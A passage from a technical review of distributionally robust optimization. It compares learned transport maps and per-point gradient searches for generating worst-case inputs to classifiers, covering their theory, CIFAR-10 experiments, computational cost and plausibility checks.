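Xu and colleagues represent $T$ as a flow. A point starts at $x$ and moves for one unit of time, at a velocity $f$ that a neural network computes from its current position and the time:

$$T(x) = x + \int_0^1 f(x(t), t)\, dt, \qquad x(0) = x.$$

Running the motion backwards inverts the map. They build a long move from several such blocks:

1. Train the first block to maximise the average loss minus $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}$ times the squared distance moved.
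2. Pass the training data through this block.
3. Train the next block on the moved data, measuring its cost from their new positions.
4. Repeat, and apply all the blocks in order to any new input.

Small blocks need less memory than one large network, and the tester can stop adding them once the loss is high enough. However, the penalty on each block covers only that block's move, as in the repeated rounds of Volpi and colleagues, so the result generally does not solve the original penalised problem. In the regression example, two exact blocks at $\gamma_x = 4$ move the input from 1 to 1.5 and then to 2.5. A single search reaches 2.5 only when $\gamma_x$ is about 2.67. A tester who uses blocks should therefore measure the transport cost from the original data.

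The tester can also train a second flow to turn random noise into realistic inputs, and place it before the first. Together, the two flows generate worst-case data without any starting records. Xu and colleagues prove conditions that an optimal distribution must satisfy, but they do not prove that training reaches one.

In their main test, Xu and colleagues used the map to attack a fixed image classifier on CIFAR-10. The map altered latent codes, short vectors from which an autoencoder can reconstruct an image. It had three blocks, each with a penalty weight of 0.1. (They report this as $\gamma = 10$ because they, like Cheng and colleagues, use $\gamma$ for the reciprocal of the penalty weight.) They compared the map with projected gradient ascent at the same average squared distance between original and altered images.

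| Test images | Accuracy | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 87.0% | 2.03 |
| Projected gradient ascent, Euclidean norm | 61.4% | 6.22 |
| Projected gradient ascent, maximum norm | 41.6% | 10.51 |
| Learned map | 24.2% | 32.32 |

This does not establish that a map finds worse data than separate searches. The map had an advantage because its budget applied to the average over images, while projected ascent limits each image separately. The Euclidean attack also looks weak. At the same Euclidean distance, it should raise the loss at least about as much as the maximum-norm attack, but it did much less damage. A fairer comparison would be with penalised ascent from each image, which also has an average budget.

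On handwritten 0s and 8s, the map did more damage than a linear program while using the same or a smaller Wasserstein distance. The linear program could move weight only between existing training images, so the map had an obvious advantage in being able to create new ones.

Xu and colleagues compare their method for training robust classifiers with that of Sinha and colleagues. They alternate several updates of the map with one update of the classifier, then attack the trained classifiers by projected gradient ascent. For changes smaller than about 20% of an image's norm, their classifiers made slightly fewer errors in all but one case. For larger changes, the advantage was much greater. These results measure the robustness of the trained classifiers, not which method found the higher loss minus cost during training.

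### Keeping each update close to the last

Training a map directly can be unstable, and the map may send too many points to the same few places. Zhu, Zhu and Xie (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Iterative Algorithms in Continuous Probability Spaces*, a paper first released in 2024, add a second penalty for moving far from the previous worst-case distribution. With the cost $c(z, z') = \tfrac12\|z - z'\|^2$, their alternating method repeats two updates:

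$$Q_{k+1} = \arg\max_Q \Big\{E_Q[\ell(\theta_k; Z)] - \gamma\, W_c(Q, P_0) - \tfrac1s W_c(Q, Q_k)\Big\},$$

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \alpha\, \nabla_\theta E_{Q_{k+1}}[\ell(\theta_k; Z)].$$

The first is a Jordan–Kinderlehrer–Otto (JKO) step with step size $s$. Unlike the blocks of Xu and colleagues, it always penalizes distance from the original data as well. In practice, a few training steps on a network replace the search over all distributions.

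Zhu and colleagues also analyse a version that solves the whole inner problem before each model update. If the loss is Lipschitz in the model's parameters and becomes convex after adding a multiple of their squared length, this version approaches a stationary point as long as each inner solution is accurate enough. The guarantee for the JKO steps requires $\gamma$ to be above the curvature threshold, where ordinary ascent already finds the best destination for every point. With $\gamma$ in this range and under further smoothness conditions, the alternating method reduces the gradient to size $\epsilon$ in about $1/\epsilon^2$ updates, up to the error in the JKO steps.

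The theorem also requires $s > 36/(\gamma - L)$, where $L$ bounds the upward curvature of the loss. The paper's first experiment used $\gamma = 0.02$ and $s = 5$. With that $\gamma$, $s$ would have to be above 1,800 for any loss, so the theorem does not cover the method tested.

The data had two classes of points in the plane, one in a single round cluster and the other in 25 small clusters on a grid. Only points of the first class could move. With the second penalty, the learned map moved them towards the clusters of the other class, as separate searches did. Without it, the map matched the separate searches less closely. The final gradient for the classifier was between 0.085 and 0.107 with the second penalty, and between 0.53 and 1.61 without it.

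The second experiment is the most direct comparison with point-by-point ascent. Zhu and colleagues turned CIFAR-10 images into vectors of 768 features with a fixed network and trained robust classifiers on these vectors. They found the worst-case vectors in four ways:

- 15 steps of gradient ascent from each vector, following Sinha and colleagues
- L-BFGS, a standard optimiser that estimates curvature from past gradients
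- a learned map alone
- L-BFGS started from the map's output

Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy on attacked feature vectors and on images with common corruptions such as blur and noise. The map alone was consistently worse than either kind of separate search. When L-BFGS started from the map's output, it came within 0.7 percentage points of the separate searches under attack, and the methods were nearly tied on corrupted images. Accuracy on unaltered images stayed near 98%. The map also reduced the number of steps L-BFGS needed, so they recommend using it here to start the search rather than replace it.

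### One ascent step per model update

Cheng and colleagues avoid the inner search altogether. They store a moved version $v_i$ of every training point $x_i$ and, at each iteration, update the points and the model once:

$$v_i \leftarrow v_i + \eta\big[\nabla_v \ell(\theta; v_i) - \gamma(v_i - x_i)\big], \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta; v_i).$$

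A single step can be enough because the model changes little between iterations, so the last $v_i$ is already close to the new worst-case point. For large datasets, each iteration uses only a batch of points.

At the same time, a network $T$ learns to reproduce the moves by minimising the average of $\|T(x_i) - v_i\|^2$. In a stress test the model stays fixed, so the method amounts to running ordinary ascent and then fitting a network to the results.

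Fitting by squared distance works poorly when similar inputs move in opposite directions. For the loss $|x|$ and a penalty of $\tfrac12(x - x_0)^2$, points just above zero move to about 1 and points just below zero to about −1. A smooth network fitted to both groups sends points near zero to the average of these destinations, zero, where the loss is lowest. Training the map on the loss itself would penalise this mistake.

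The convergence proof for the two updates assumes that the loss is smooth and that, for every data point, $h(v) = \ell(\theta; v) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|v - x\|^2$ has a unique maximum and satisfies

$$\tfrac12\|\nabla h(v)\|^2 \ge \mu\big(\max h - h(v)\big)$$

for some $\mu > 0$. This is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. The method then makes the gradients as small as $\epsilon$ in about $1/\epsilon^2$ iterations. That is fewer than the $1/\epsilon^4$ implied by Sinha and colleagues' bound, but the new theorem assumes exact gradients over the whole distribution, not estimates from single data points.

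Cheng and colleagues emphasise that their theory applies at every penalty weight. Below the curvature threshold, however, it has to assume the condition, which implies that any point with zero gradient is a global maximum and so rules out the poor local maxima that make low weights difficult. The theorem also covers only the moved points, not the network that approximates them.

They prove the same rate for a reversed game, in which the model adapts to each shifted distribution. This result requires the loss, averaged over the moved data, to remain strongly convex in the model's parameters throughout training.

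In a small regression problem with 200 points and a penalty weight of 2, the single-step method and a full inner search at every model update reached the same solution, after 751 and 752 model updates respectively. The single-step method computed the gradients for the moved points 751 times, 30% fewer than the 1,078 times for the full search. The difference was not larger because each full search started from the previous solution, and later searches often needed only one gradient.

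The image experiments used 1,000 handwritten digits and 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, again represented as latent codes. On both datasets the gradients shrank steadily, and so did the difference between the network's output and the moved points. To test the network on new digits, Cheng and colleagues compared its changes with those of the most similar training digits, and the two looked alike. They do not report how much loss the network's changes caused on new images, or how much a fresh search from the same images would have caused.

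### Comparing the cost of maps and searches

None of these experiments compares a learned map with separate searches using the same total computation. Cheng and colleagues count gradients for the moved points but not the computation used to train the network. Zhu and colleagues count the L-BFGS steps that the map saves but not the steps used to train it.

Xu and colleagues trained three blocks for 15 passes each. If they used all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, this took about 2.25 million loss gradients, enough for 15-step searches from 150,000 new images. The map's own calculations take additional compute. This rough calculation suggests that a tester with a few thousand records will usually do better with separate searches, but a map may be worth training for someone who needs millions of altered records or can't compute gradients of the model during the test.

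The tester can also combine the two by applying the map, taking a few ascent steps from its output with the cost still measured from the original record, and keeping the result if its loss minus cost is higher. Running a full search on a small random sample of new records would show how much loss the map misses.

### Whether the generated data could occur

Neither a small transport cost nor a learned map guarantees that an altered record is possible. In tabular data, for example, a smooth map can produce impossible combinations of age and education. With images, working with latent codes helps because the decoder tends to produce smooth shapes rather than scattered pixel noise. But the decoder returns an image even for codes unlike those of any real image, and it may be unable to produce rare but real images that were missing from its training data.

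The papers assess plausibility only by looking at examples. Xu and colleagues describe the map's changes to CIFAR-10 images as more meaningful than those of projected ascent, and Cheng and colleagues describe their altered digits as meaningful deformations towards a different class. Zhu and colleagues alter feature vectors in their CIFAR-10 experiment, so there are no altered images to inspect.

Deforming an input towards another class is a problem when its label stays fixed. Xu and colleagues show 0s gradually turning into 8s. If the result really is an 8, a classifier that predicts 8 is correct, but the test counts an error because the label is still 0. This could also explain some of the fall in accuracy from 87% to 24% on CIFAR-10.

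To check for this, the tester can mix a random sample of altered images with real ones and ask several people to label them without seeing the recorded labels. If people still choose the original label and the model does not, the model has failed. If they choose the model's answer, the map has changed the object. If they cannot agree, the image is probably not a fair test. For tables, the tester can first reject records that break known rules and then ask someone who knows the data to review a sample of the rest.

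Another approach is to allow only maps that represent a believable change. The 2026 tutorial on decision-making by Cheng and colleagues gives the example of a uniform rise in demand, $T(u) = u + \delta$. For a chain of shops, this map raises demand at every shop by the same amount, which preserves the relationships between shops. The tester then has to search over only one number, $\delta$, and can compare it with past rises in demand. However, such a restriction can miss a model's weakness, as in the regression example with errors of 1 and −1, where no common shift could expose it.
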